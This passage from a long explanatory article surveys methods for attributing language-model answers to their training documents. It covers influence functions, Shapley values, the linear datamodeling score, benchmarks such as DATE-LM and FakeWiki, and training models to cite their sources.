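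- The formula extrapolates in a straight line.
- The calculation of H⁻¹ is itself approximate.

Bae and colleagues found that most of the mismatch in every task they tried came from the different starting point, the damping and the unfinished training. They argue that these are differences between two quantities, and that the formula is a good estimate of one of them, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. To compute it, one starts from the finished model and cancels the influence of one example, while penalising changes to the parameters and to the model's predictions on the training data. Roughly, it describes the result of removing the effect of one document from the finished model while changing as little else as possible.

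They compared the estimates for five image-recognition networks using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.12 with retraining from scratch and from 0.52 to 0.99 with the forgetting measure. Each comparison used only about 20 deleted examples, but the difference is large and consistent.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions remain useful, since finding mislabelled or influential examples doesn't usually require an exact prediction of what retraining would do. That seems right for a developer who wants to find the documents behind a bad answer. But a high influence score does not establish an author's claim that the model could not have given an answer without their book, because that claim is about a model that never learned from the book.

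### Are the estimates fragile?

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) reported that small changes to a network could make the estimates much less accurate. They trained a tiny network on measurements of 150 iris flowers. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining when large parameters were penalised during training, and 0.51 when they weren't. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the estimates were also less accurate for deeper networks. Accuracy varied a lot between test examples. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, even the results of retraining were noisy, which made the estimates hard to judge.

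Later work supports only part of this. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the iris experiment 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. Bae and colleagues did not find a strong relationship with depth either. Epifano and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the test. To save time, researchers often remove an example and continue training from the existing parameters. In larger networks, the loss can then jump as the model moves away from the minimum it had reached, so the change they treat as the example's true effect is partly a result of the extra training. But Epifano and colleagues also found that the influence estimates became much less accurate when they moved to larger networks and datasets. They also show two sets of estimates that have the same rank correlation with the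 true changes, 0.85, even though one set matches those changes closely and the other deviates considerably.

The evidence that a model's depth or width makes the formula disagree with retraining is therefore weak. But there is still no general guarantee that the two will agree, so researchers have to measure the agreement for each kind of model. For small language models, Sindlinger and colleagues found that the highest-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or grammatical pattern in question.

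### Influence as a distribution

Training the same model twice on the same data gives two different models, because the initial parameters and the order of the examples are random. This randomness can hide the effect of a single document. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effects of removing 50 passages, one at a time, from a training set of only 1,024. To average out the noise, the researchers repeated the experiment with 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

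*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that we should treat influence as a change in the whole range of models that training could produce. Removing an example might shift the average prediction, or leave the average nearly unchanged but make the predictions much more variable. In the paper's small regression problem, one data point had the largest effect on the average, while another had a modest effect on it but greatly reduced the uncertainty. A method that measures only changes in the average would miss most of the second point's importance.

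On this view, a citation would be a statement about probabilities. For example, 95% of models trained on the full corpus might give 1932 as the bridge's opening date, compared with 60% of models trained without a certain set of documents. This is more honest than naming a single cause, but it doesn't explain why one particular model gave that answer, which is what someone using a chatbot wants to know. Unrolling can help because researchers can hold the random choices of the actual training run fixed.

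Mlodozeniec and colleagues also respond to the objection that a neural network's loss is not convex, or bowl-shaped. They prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation when training lasts long enough, even if the loss is not convex. This may explain why the formula sometimes works better than its original derivation suggests. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) extends the distributional approach to large language models without using the Hessian.

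### When a thousand documents state the same fact

Better approximations won't solve every problem. Suppose 1,000 documents state a fact, and a model needs any ten of them to learn it. If the rest of the corpus stays the same, the model still learns the fact with 990 of them removed, but not with 991 removed. Each document's leave-one-out effect is therefore exactly zero, even though the model learned the fact from these documents.

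Influence scores also get weaker as the model becomes more certain. Yu and colleagues explain that if the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the usual gradient contains a factor of 1 − p. At 99% confidence, this makes the gradient a hundredth of the one they get with a loss function based on the token's odds. When they taught a model invented facts and increased the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share of true sources that EK-FAC recovered fell from 70% to 45%. For another method, TRAK, the share fell from about 90% to under 10%.

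An obvious response is to measure the influence of groups. The usual method adds up the members' scores, but this can go wrong even for the mean of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20. Removing only the 8 has no effect, because it equals the mean, but if the 20 has already been removed, removing the 8 lowers the mean from 5 to 4. Removing both lowers the mean by 4, while the two influence estimates add up to a drop of only 2.4. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) found that such sums often rank groups well on real datasets even when the predicted sizes of the effects are badly wrong, but showed that this need not hold in general.

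*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for each pair of examples. The term is large when both examples push the model in the same direction. On small models, this brought the estimates much closer to the results of retraining. Scores within a group can also cancel out. If half the documents about a bridge give one date and half give another, the total could be near zero even though both halves have strong effects. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) therefore clusters the members by their effect before combining them. Neither correction would solve the case of the thousand documents, because removing any pair of them also changes nothing. The model loses the knowledge only after 991 removals, and calculations made close to the finished model cannot detect that loss.

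Removing all thousand documents and retraining would show their combined effect, but someone first has to find them all. If they miss ten, the retrained model can still state the fact, and the documents they removed appear to have had no influence. Even removing the complete group doesn't show how to divide the credit among the documents.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, do provide a rule. Imagine adding the documents to the training set one at a time in random order, and giving each one credit for the improvement that follows. A document's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

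φ(z) = average of [U(S and z) − U(S)]

Here S is the set of documents that came before z, and U measures how well a model trained on a set performs. In our example, U is 1 if the model knows the fact and 0 if it does not. Only the tenth document in each order changes U, and each of the thousand is equally likely to be tenth, so each receives 1/1,000.

Deng and colleagues list four conditions for assigning credit, and only the Shapley value meets all of them. A document that never helps gets no credit, documents that contribute equally get equal credit, values add up across different measures of performance, and the shares sum to the value of the whole dataset. But an exact calculation needs a trained model for every possible subset of the documents, which means about a trillion models for only 40 documents. Random sampling greatly reduces the number of models, but that number still grows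 at least in proportion to the number of documents.

The result also depends on how much weight each subset gets. Data Banzhaf, an alternative designed to withstand random variation in training, weights all subsets equally. A typical subset of our thousand documents contains about 500, which is already more than enough, so adding another document almost never matters.

| Measure | Result in the example | What an accurate citation could state |
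|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 for each document | No single document was necessary |
| Group removal | 1 for all 1,000 together, 0 for any 990 | The model learned the fact from this group |
| Shapley value | 1/1,000 for each document | Each document has an equal share of the credit |
| Data Banzhaf | Practically 0 for each document | An extra document would rarely have mattered |

The Shapley value at least divides up all the credit, which is useful for authors who want payment, but it rewards copying. If 900 of the thousand documents were copies of one publisher's article, that publisher would get 90% of the credit.

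When only one document states the fact and that document is enough to teach it, every measure in the table gives it full credit. The council newsletter might be such a document for the obscure footbridge.

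## Tests against models retrained without the data

The most direct way to check whether a document is a causal source of an answer is to train a model without it and see whether the answer changes. Nobody can afford to do this repeatedly for a leading chatbot, but researchers have done it many times with small models. Under favourable conditions, the best attribution methods now predict the results of this retraining very well.

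### How the linear datamodeling score works

Removing one document at a time is an inefficient test. Each training run checks only one influence score, and the effect may be smaller than the random variation between runs. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) checks many scores at once:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data. Researchers often use 100 subsets, each with half the documents.
2. Train a model on each subset and record the output of interest, such as its loss on the answer.
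3. Predict each output by adding up the influence scores of the documents in that subset.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted output and by actual output, and calculate the rank correlation between the two lists.

The LDS is the average of these correlations over all the answers in the test. Suppose a corpus has six documents, and a method scores how much each one helps a model give the right opening date for a footbridge. Document A gets 5, B gets 3, C gets 1, D and E get 0, and F gets −1 because it states a wrong date. We train five models on three documents each.

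| Documents kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Actual probability of the right date | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 8 | 1 | 80% | 1 |
| A, C, F | 5 | 2 | 55% | 3 |
| B, C, E | 4 | 3 | 60% | 2 |
| C, D, E | 1 | 4 | 20% | 5 |
| D, E, F | −1 | 5 | 25% | 4 |

Four of the ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4. The rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24), or 0.8.

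The LDS depends only on ranks, so a method can get a high score while being wrong about the size of every effect. Random variation in training lowers the LDS even for a perfect method. To reduce this noise, *LoRIF* trained five models on each of 100 subsets and averaged their outputs, which took 500 training runs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) instead derives a correction for the noise.

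A more basic problem is that adding up scores hides how documents work together. A model might be able to learn a fact from either of two documents alone, or it might need both. Shapley values give each document half the credit in both cases, but removing one document matters only in the second, where the model no longer learns the fact. As *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out, an evaluation based only on individual scores can't distinguish such cases.

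The test also reveals little about well-known facts. When a thousand documents state a fact, a model retrained on almost any random half of the corpus will still learn it, so the LDS will depend on small differences in the retrained models' confidence.

### Near-perfect predictions for small models

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) ask how one particular model, rather than the average over many training runs, would have behaved if its training data had been different. They fix the initial parameters and the order of the data, so that any difference between two runs comes from the data alone.

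The program then works backwards through the training run. At each step, it reloads the model's state and calculates how much each document in that step's batch affected the final output. This is unrolled differentiation without the usual approximations, so it gives the exact rate at which the output changes as a document's weight in training changes.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested this by leaving out a random 1% of the training data. For a small image classifier, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, on a collection of instructions and answers, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. MAGIC scored 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. Its scores fell as they left out more data, up to a maximum of 20%, because it extrapolates in a straight line.

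*Bergson* (2026), which presents open-source attribution software, independently checked the published scores for MAGIC, SOURCE and EK-FAC. Its developers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times, and got comparable scores.

These results are impressive, but explaining one answer takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and each further answer takes the same amount again. Training also has to be "smooth", meaning roughly that doubling a small change in a document's weight doubles its effect. Many standard training procedures don't satisfy this, and finding a variant that does can take work. Developers can instead train normally for a few hundred steps and begin the analysis there, but the method then can't measure the influence of documents used in those first steps. A developer who wanted such citations would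 have to plan for them before training.

When each subset leaves out a random 1% of the data, any given document is missing from only about one subset in a hundred, so the LDS mostly measures how well the method predicts the combined effect of many documents. A citation has to identify the few documents that mattered most, so even an LDS of 0.97 doesn't mean that 97% of citations would be accurate.

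### Where the estimates go wrong

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied the errors of attribution methods that follow the training run. They removed one example from the update in which the model saw it, replayed the rest of the run exactly, and measured the change in loss. They then compared many such changes with the methods' estimates.

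The largest avoidable error came from assuming that each update follows only the current gradient, as existing methods do. Developers train nearly all modern language models with AdamW, which also keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the step for each parameter. When Deng and colleagues accounted for this, the rank correlation for GPT-2 rose from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest learning rate they tried and from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest. For Llama 3.2-1B, a Meta model that they fine-tuned on instructions, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest rate and from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest.

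Most of the remaining error comes from assuming that the effect of removing an example is linear. This error grows with the learning rate and with the number of training steps after the example, since small errors accumulate. In tests on small image classifiers, the method ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly for batches near the end of training and less well for earlier ones. This is a problem for citing data from the first stage of training, where a chatbot learns most of its facts, because that stage is long and generally uses higher learning rates than these fine-tuning tests did.

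Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of the error for each example that doesn't require retraining. For image classifiers, the rank correlation between the estimated and true errors was between 0.83 and 0.89. If a similar estimate worked for language models, a citation system could withhold the citations with the highest estimated error, which might be more useful than a small improvement in average accuracy.

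### Attribution methods against simpler tools

LDS tests require hundreds of training runs, so *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares methods by how well they perform practical tasks. Its benchmark uses models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters.

The first task is to choose training data. With a 1-billion-parameter model at a later stage of training, random selection gave an average accuracy of 49.8% on seven tests. Selecting by gradient similarity raised this to 50.3% but took 11 times as much computation. Keyword search did equally well with almost no extra computation, and a classifier that looks for educational text reached 50.6%. For fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model, gradient similarity did worse than random selection on all three tests.

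The second task is to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. In a harder version, the harmless data includes safe refusals of toxic requests. The third task is to find the training examples that support a fact. In older benchmarks, keyword search often did best at this because the evidence shared words with the question. Jiao and colleagues therefore replaced names in the evidence with related but incorrect ones, such as Google in place of Microsoft, and trained the model on the altered facts. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1-8B. The first two columns of scores summarise precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, and the last gives the share of supporting examples among the 50 ranked highest.

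| Method | Finding unsafe examples | With safe refusals mixed in | Finding evidence for facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Not tested | Not tested | 0.31 |
| Similarity of the model's internal activity | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| LESS, which adjusts gradients for the optimiser | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.83 | 0.82 | Not applicable |

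Keyword search fails when the wording no longer reveals which examples are relevant, so attribution methods can clearly add something. But comparing the model's internal activity takes much less compute than comparing gradients, and it found the evidence equally well at this size. Every attribution method made errors on the refusals, apparently because a refusal resembles the toxic request it responds to. A citation system could likewise mistake a page that debunks a claim for one that makes it.

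Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, ask how training on the answer would affect the model's predictions of each document, rather than how each document affected the answer. They make two copies of the model and train each for ten steps, one to make the answer more probable and the other to make it less probable. They then measure the loss on every training passage under both copies and rank the passages by the size of the difference.

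One study tested a new method for finding the training passages behind an answer, using small GPT-2-style models trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and on 2 million tokens of literature. It scored each method by giving the model one extra training step on the passages that method ranked highest and measuring how much the probability of the answer changed. With the top 20 Wikipedia passages, the average change was 77% for the new method, 68% for keyword search and 9% for random passages. With only the top passage, keyword search produced the larger change. The new method's advantage was much larger on literature, where a model may imitate an author's style without repeating any particular words. There, the change with the top 20 passages was 471% for the new method and 104% for keyword search.

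Berdoz and colleagues also tested the method by retraining without the 20, 50 or 100 passages it ranked highest. This raised the loss on the generated text more than removing the passages chosen by the rival methods did. They tested only four generated samples, all from the literature model. Because the method ranks passages by the absolute size of the difference, a passage that made the answer less likely can rank as highly as one that supported it.

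The method also takes a lot of computation. Running a whole corpus through two copies of a model takes roughly two-thirds as much computation as training on it once, because a training step takes about three times as much as a prediction. Without a way to narrow the search, every citation would require this much computation.

### Different methods rank different documents

If several methods independently picked the same documents, we could have more confidence in those choices even without retraining, but the methods mostly pick different ones. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods on seven base models with up to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on five datasets. The methods compared documents by their gradients, the model's internal activity, embeddings from a separate model, or shared words.

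Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately in their full rankings. The correlation between gradient methods and text-embedding methods was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth then tried an easier test, using one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for pairs of methods that used the same kind of information. Among the other pairs, only those pairing a shared-word method with a text-embedding method exceeded 65%.

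This is partly because the methods respond to different kinds of similarity. Instructions that recur throughout a dataset often distorted the results of keyword search. Methods based on gradients or internal activity tended to group examples by the behaviour they teach, and sometimes put refusals of unsafe requests together with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff date.

Schoenegger and Roth didn't retrain any models without the chosen documents, so their experiment doesn't establish which method is right. It does show that the choice of method can determine who gets cited. They warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. In a dispute over payment, for example, the parties would need to agree on a method before seeing its results.

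### Is a document the right unit?

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) used retraining to test whether influence scores could find the causes of toxic language. They trained Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters, on a billion tokens of web text. They then used EK-FAC and toxic passages from a public benchmark to estimate how much each training document contributed to the model's tendency to write such text. Finally, they deleted the highest-scoring documents and trained a new model from scratch.

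Deleting up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of them reduced it by 33%, but the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 21%, and its accuracy at guessing the last word of a story passage fell by 13%. When the researchers instead used an ordinary toxicity classifier to find toxic documents and replaced those with clean text, the same model's toxicity fell by about 39% and its perplexity did not rise. This comparison favours the classifier, however, because the researchers also used it to grade the results.

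Coalson and colleagues identified two problems with the scores. Documents could score highly because of punctuation and common words such as "the", which help a model predict both toxic and harmless text. Also, most documents with some toxic content are otherwise harmless, so a single score for the whole document can hide its few toxic sentences.

They made several changes. They subtracted each token's estimated influence on harmless text from its influence on toxic text. They then selected tokens in the top 1%, along with the words right next to them, starting with documents where many such tokens occurred together and stopping at 2% of the corpus. Finally, they kept the selected tokens in the training data but penalized new models for predicting them.

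The researchers generated 25 continuations of each test prompt and recorded the toxicity score of the most toxic one. The average of these scores fell by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5 across four models with up to about a billion parameters. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4. For Pythia-160M, that share dropped from 56% to 5%, while perplexity rose by only 4%. The side effects were larger for bigger models, and the perplexity of a Llama model with about a billion parameters rose by 29%. Coalson and colleagues suspect that the bigger models had too little training data for their size.

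We can't credit the whole improvement to finer scoring, because penalising a token teaches the model not to produce it, while deleting the token only stops the model from learning from it. Still, the failure of the first experiment is good evidence that a document can be too large a unit. A citation to a 10,000-word article may be correct because part of it influenced the answer, but a citation to the specific passage would be more useful and easier to check.

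Systems could still display whole documents but score them more carefully. Yu and colleagues got better results by building a document's score from its most influential tokens. This method would suit a fact stated in one sentence of a council newsletter. Toxicity is harder to trace because a model learns it from many places, and even a perfect list of the responsible passages might be too long for anyone to read.

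### Five claims that need different evidence

A document can affect a model without being the reason the model behaves as it does. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) separates five questions that researchers might try to answer about training data. The paper is mainly about how developers should choose that data, but the distinctions also apply to citation.

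| Question | Evidence it needs | What that evidence leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Influence estimates for a stated output and a stated change to the data | That the same data would be useful in later training |
| What might explain the contribution? | Inspection of the data's content, wording and structure, and of rival explanations | That the pattern people notice is the one the model depends on |
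| Does the relationship predict new cases? | Predictions tested on evidence that played no part in making them | That predicting influence scores also predicts the effect of changing the data |
| Does a change to the data help? | A comparison that isolates the change and measures its side effects | That the reason for making the change was right, or that it would work elsewhere |
| How does the data shape the computation? | A separately tested account linking the data, the model's internal activity and its behaviour | That this account identifies the best data for future training |

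Matlin and colleagues apply this to the toxicity experiment. The failed deletions showed that the original scores worked at the wrong level of detail. The revised scores suggested that dense clusters of toxic tokens were the explanation. Training with the penalty and testing the models' internal activity gave limited evidence about what the intervention does and how it works. But Coalson and colleagues used the same body of web text throughout, so nobody knows whether the explanation holds for other data. A classifier that flags toxic tokens using little compute might also do as well, once we account for the compute needed to calculate influence.

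Listing a training document beside an answer amounts to only the first claim in the table, and even that claim has to specify a change to the training data. Removing the document, giving it less weight and replacing it are different changes, and an estimate for one doesn't necessarily hold for the others. Readers may also assume that the document's text shows why it mattered. That is a separate claim, and a relevant-looking passage isn't enough to prove it.

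### Inferring accuracy for models too large to retrain

An LDS test with 100 half-sized subsets takes as much training as 50 full runs. For Olmo 3's first training stage, this would mean processing nearly 300 trillion tokens. No company is likely to do that much training to check its citations, so we have to infer the accuracy of a leading model's citations from much smaller tests.

Most of those tests are very small. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), a September paper about attribution for large models, still used GPT-2 and a small set of Wikipedia articles for its retraining test. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, checked estimates against retraining for OLMo-3-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. But they trained it on only 512 additional sequences of 128 tokens each, about one ninety-millionth of the data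 in Olmo 3's first training stage, and removed 50 of those sequences one at a time. Their software also calculated scores for a 110-billion-parameter model, which shows that the calculation is feasible at that size, but they did not check those scores by retraining.

*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) provides the best evidence that small models can stand in for large ones. Changes to the mix of training data generally had very similar effects on the predictions of a large model and of models up to 175 times smaller. Models 370 times smaller were usually poor predictors of the effects on the large model. Coalson and colleagues likewise found that tokens selected with their smallest model worked about as well for models several times its size.

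This makes a serious test more affordable. If training a stand-in took a 175th of the computation needed for a leading model, training it on 100 subsets, each half the size of the full dataset, would take a little under a third of the computation of one full run. That is still an enormous expense, but a large company could pay it once to evaluate a method that it planned to use for years. However, even if the stand-in and the leading model respond similarly to a change in the overall mix of data, they may not respond similarly to the removal of one document.

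Researchers could also replace retraining with the one-step test that Berdoz and colleagues used. On GPT-2, *LoRIF* found that this test and LDS gave similar results for attribution methods, except for similarity of internal activity, which was one of the two best methods at finding evidence in DATE-LM's test of an 8-billion-parameter model. *LoRIF* recommends the one-step test, which takes less computation, for frontier models. But the tests' agreement on GPT-2 doesn't show that they would agree on a model thousands of times larger.

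Smaller stand-in models are likely to be least helpful for obscure facts, which are also the facts for which naming a single document makes the most sense. A smaller model can memorise less, so it may never learn a fact that a leading model learned from one newsletter, such as the opening date of a footbridge. Then removing the newsletter from the small model's training data can't show where the leading model learned the date.

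## Experiments in which the source document is known

Researchers can avoid most of the cost of retraining by writing some of the training documents themselves. They invent a fact, such as the opening date of a bridge that doesn't exist, and train a model on a document that states it. If the model can then give the date, it presumably learned the date from that document, so the researchers know the right citation before they test any method of finding it.

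These experiments work only if the model couldn't answer the questions beforehand. *ContinuousBench* (2026) includes a check of this. On one of its two sets of questions, models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters got about 1% right before training on the documents, and 88% and 96% afterwards. On the other set, which covers news, they already got 10% and 14% right without the documents, so not every correct answer after training can be attributed to the new text.

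Researchers can also add decoy documents to the training data. Yu and colleagues taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented functions that each return a constant value, then added documents phrased like the test questions but about irrelevant functions. With these decoys present, TRAK found almost none of the right documents. Correcting for the model's confidence and counting only the most influential tokens in each document raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. But plain keyword search did well throughout because the name of each invented function was a strong clue to the right documents, so a harder test would have to remove that clue.

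### Invented encyclopedia articles

Xiaomin Li, Andrzej Banburski-Fahey and Jaron Lanier of Microsoft built such a test for *DataDignity*. They used three language models to write encyclopedia articles about people, places and events that don't exist, and removed any whose titles seemed to refer to something real. They call the remaining 3,537 articles FakeWiki. For each article they generated five questions with answers of at most five words. They then continued training nine open models, with 1.1 billion to 8 billion parameters, on the articles and rewritten versions of them, but not on the questions. The task is to rank the documents by how well they support a model's answer.

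The collection also contains near-copies, or "anti-documents", which keep the article's subject and style and much of its wording but lack the facts needed to answer the five questions. If the original gives the year an invented bridge opened, the near-copy might describe the same bridge without the year. A search for the bridge's name would find both, but a reader couldn't check the date in the near-copy. The near-copies therefore test whether a method can find evidence for a fact and not just a page on the same topic. Paraphrases of the original count as correct, and so do articles on unrelated subjects in which the researchers hid the same facts.

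The best method was a small neural network that the researchers trained on 80% of the articles to match answers with their sources, then tested on the rest. It used the wording of the text, the target model's internal activity, or both. On average, a correct document was among its ten highest-ranked results 52.2% of the time (a mean Recall@10 of 52.2). In the full *DataDignity* paper, the strongest of eleven ordinary retrieval methods scored 37.3. The abstract on Microsoft's website gives 35.0 for the strongest of seven.

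These averages include four sets of disguised questions. On plain questions, the network scored 77.2, compared with 55.7 for the best retrieval method, and ranked a correct document first 40% to 60% of the time, depending on the model.

At a score of 52, a user who opened all ten links would find support for the answer in about half of cases. They couldn't reliably tell in advance whether the links would help, since the researchers leave calibrated confidence to future work. An auditor might still find it useful to read ten documents instead of thousands. A chatbot that displayed only the top result would often be wrong, even for simple questions. A real corpus would also be harder to search, because it contains far more documents and because the network learned from thousands of answers whose sources the researchers already knew.

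The network's advantage over ordinary retrieval was largest for the larger models. Li and his co-authors suggest that more information about sources can be recovered from these models' internal activity, but their figures only weakly support this. The advantage grew mostly because retrieval did worse. On the disguised questions, the best retrieval score fell from 44.4 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 24.2 for one with 8 billion, while the network's score rose only from 49.2 to 51.1.

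The experiment also doesn't test whether a model would have answered differently without a particular document. Because the models trained on paraphrases as well as the originals, deleting the original article might not have changed the answer. This would matter for Lanier's wider proposal to credit people for their data.

### Training a model to name its sources

Another approach is to train the model to cite its sources from memory. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, using a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each fact appeared in only one document, and each document had an identifier made from the first three letters of the surnames in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They continued the model's training on the documents with these identifiers attached,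 then used half of the documents to teach it to answer questions and cite an identifier. They tested it on the other half.

Attaching the identifier once, at the beginning or end of the document, worked poorly. When it followed every sentence, the model's first choice of identifier was right for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. With random eight-digit numbers as identifiers, the figure was 39.8%. The model also had to see each document several times, with its sentences in a different order each time. Repeating the identifiers made the training text about 80% longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. A version that used the identifier only once did less damage, but the model had to recite the rest of the document before each citation.

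The documents were simple sentences built from templates, such as "Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams". Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried the idea on about 390 million tokens of mostly real text, which combined Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers with some 7,000 invented documents. They used titles as identifiers. When they simply added the title to each passage, a 7-billion-parameter model got only 2.4% of citations right for questions about the papers, and the same share for questions about the invented documents. Repeating the identifier after each fact, as Khalifa and colleagues had done, hardly helped.

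Huang and colleagues then trained the model to link sources and facts in both directions. To teach it to recall facts from a given source, they used a language model to write questions that name a document and ask about something in it. To teach it to recall the sources of given facts, they generated questions that draw on two to four related documents, with answers that cite a title for each claim. This added 2.75 billion tokens, seven times the original corpus. The table gives the resulting citation precision, the percentage of citations that were correct.

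| Model | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | Invented documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | 23.9 | 19.7 | 20.0 | 10.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 40.9 | 33.2 | 34.8 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 29.0 | 25.9 | 13.2 | 13.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 31.7 | 30.7 | 39.3 | 36.2 |

For Wikipedia and the web pages, a citation counted as right if the document supported the claim. For the other two, it had to match one particular document. Precision rose with every increase in size within a model family, although the gains from 7 billion to 14 billion parameters were mostly smaller than those from 3 billion to 7 billion. It also rose with more practice text, and in a separate test on the invented documents it was still rising when the added text reached 16 times the original. But even in the best result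 in the table, about six citations in ten were wrong.

The model had learned which titles belonged to which documents, but could not always use this to cite sources for its answers. In a test with only the invented documents, a 7-billion-parameter model named a document's title 95% of the time after reading the whole document. Given a question and its own answer, it ranked the right title first 54% of the time and in the top ten 88% of the time. Without the two-way training, repeating the documents more often improved the model's recall of titles but made its citations slightly worse.

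The training had side effects, but teaching the model to cite doesn't seem to have caused most of them. After training on the invented documents alone, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.7 to 26.5, and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 50.5%. A model trained on the same documents without titles had even higher perplexity, 32.2, and almost the same trivia score. The main cause was probably the narrow range of the training text, and mixing in ordinary training data might avoid much of the damage. The two-way training improved the 7-billion-parameter model's answers about the invented documents, from 24.8% to 31.9% correct. The longest run took 320 GPU hours, compared with 43 for the version that only added titles.

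In a successor study, *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to name the dataset behind an answer instead of the document. They gave each of five datasets its own tag, which the model adds to its answer when a developer puts a special marker in the prompt. The models named the right dataset about 96% of the time, though choosing among five very different datasets is much easier than choosing among millions of documents. Mo and colleagues argue that the dataset is the right unit, because a model's behaviour usually comes from many examples together and developers tend to remove or reweight whole datasets. Knowing the dataset may be enough for a developer looking for the origin of a fault, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to check a date.

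### Correct citations and causal sources

A model that produces the right title may have guessed it. Wikipedia titles are often just the name of the thing in question, and Huang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model got 20% of its Wikipedia citations right without any training on the corpus. To check how easily the invented documents' titles could be guessed, they ranked all 6,822 by similarity to the question and answer. The right title came 208th on average. The model still cited correctly about 40% of the time when the title was little help, compared with 56% when it was an obvious match. So it had learned to associate facts with documents, though it also used the titles as clues. Some of its errors came from misleading titles. For example, when asked how Boston was addressing the digital divide, it cited a document called "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure", which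 didn't support its answer.

Even a real association doesn't establish that the document caused the answer. Huang and colleagues reply that their method teaches the model each fact together with the document's title, so naming the title is evidence of where the fact came from. This is convincing for the invented documents, because the model could not have learned their facts elsewhere, but much less so for a famous fact such as the opening date of the Sydney Harbour Bridge, which the model could have learned from other pages.

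Models can also attach citations to answers that came from somewhere else. *Cited but Unused* (2026) gave models passages to answer from, after replacing the relevant fact in them. When a model gave the original fact anyway, it must have been relying on memory. Four models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters cited a passage for between 89% and 100% of these claims, even though the passage stated something different. The samples were small, with 35 to 70 such claims per model, and the citations were to supplied text, not to training data. Still, the result suggests that the process that produces a citation can be quite separate from the one that produces the answer.

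The dataset tags raise a similar doubt. A separate classifier with 1 billion parameters identified the right dataset about 98% of the time, slightly more often than the specially trained models. If another program can work out the tag from the text, a correct tag isn't evidence that the model has access to the origins of its knowledge. Mo and colleagues answer that their models still named the right dataset when they could reply only with the letter of a multiple-choice answer, while the other methods failed. But the models could still read the question, which might have been enough to identify the dataset.

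*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables of data, distinguishes the recorded origin of a training example from the measured effect of removing it. In experiments with invented documents, researchers already have a record of the origin, but they still have to retrain the model without a document to measure its effect.

### From small collections to a full corpus

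Both attempts to teach document citation started from existing models, so a company wouldn't have to train a new one from scratch. It would have to prepare every document it wanted the model to cite, then train the model further on those documents. Huang and colleagues prepared theirs by merging near-duplicates and using a language model to write new titles for documents whose titles were missing, vague or repeated, which would be an enormous job on the open web.

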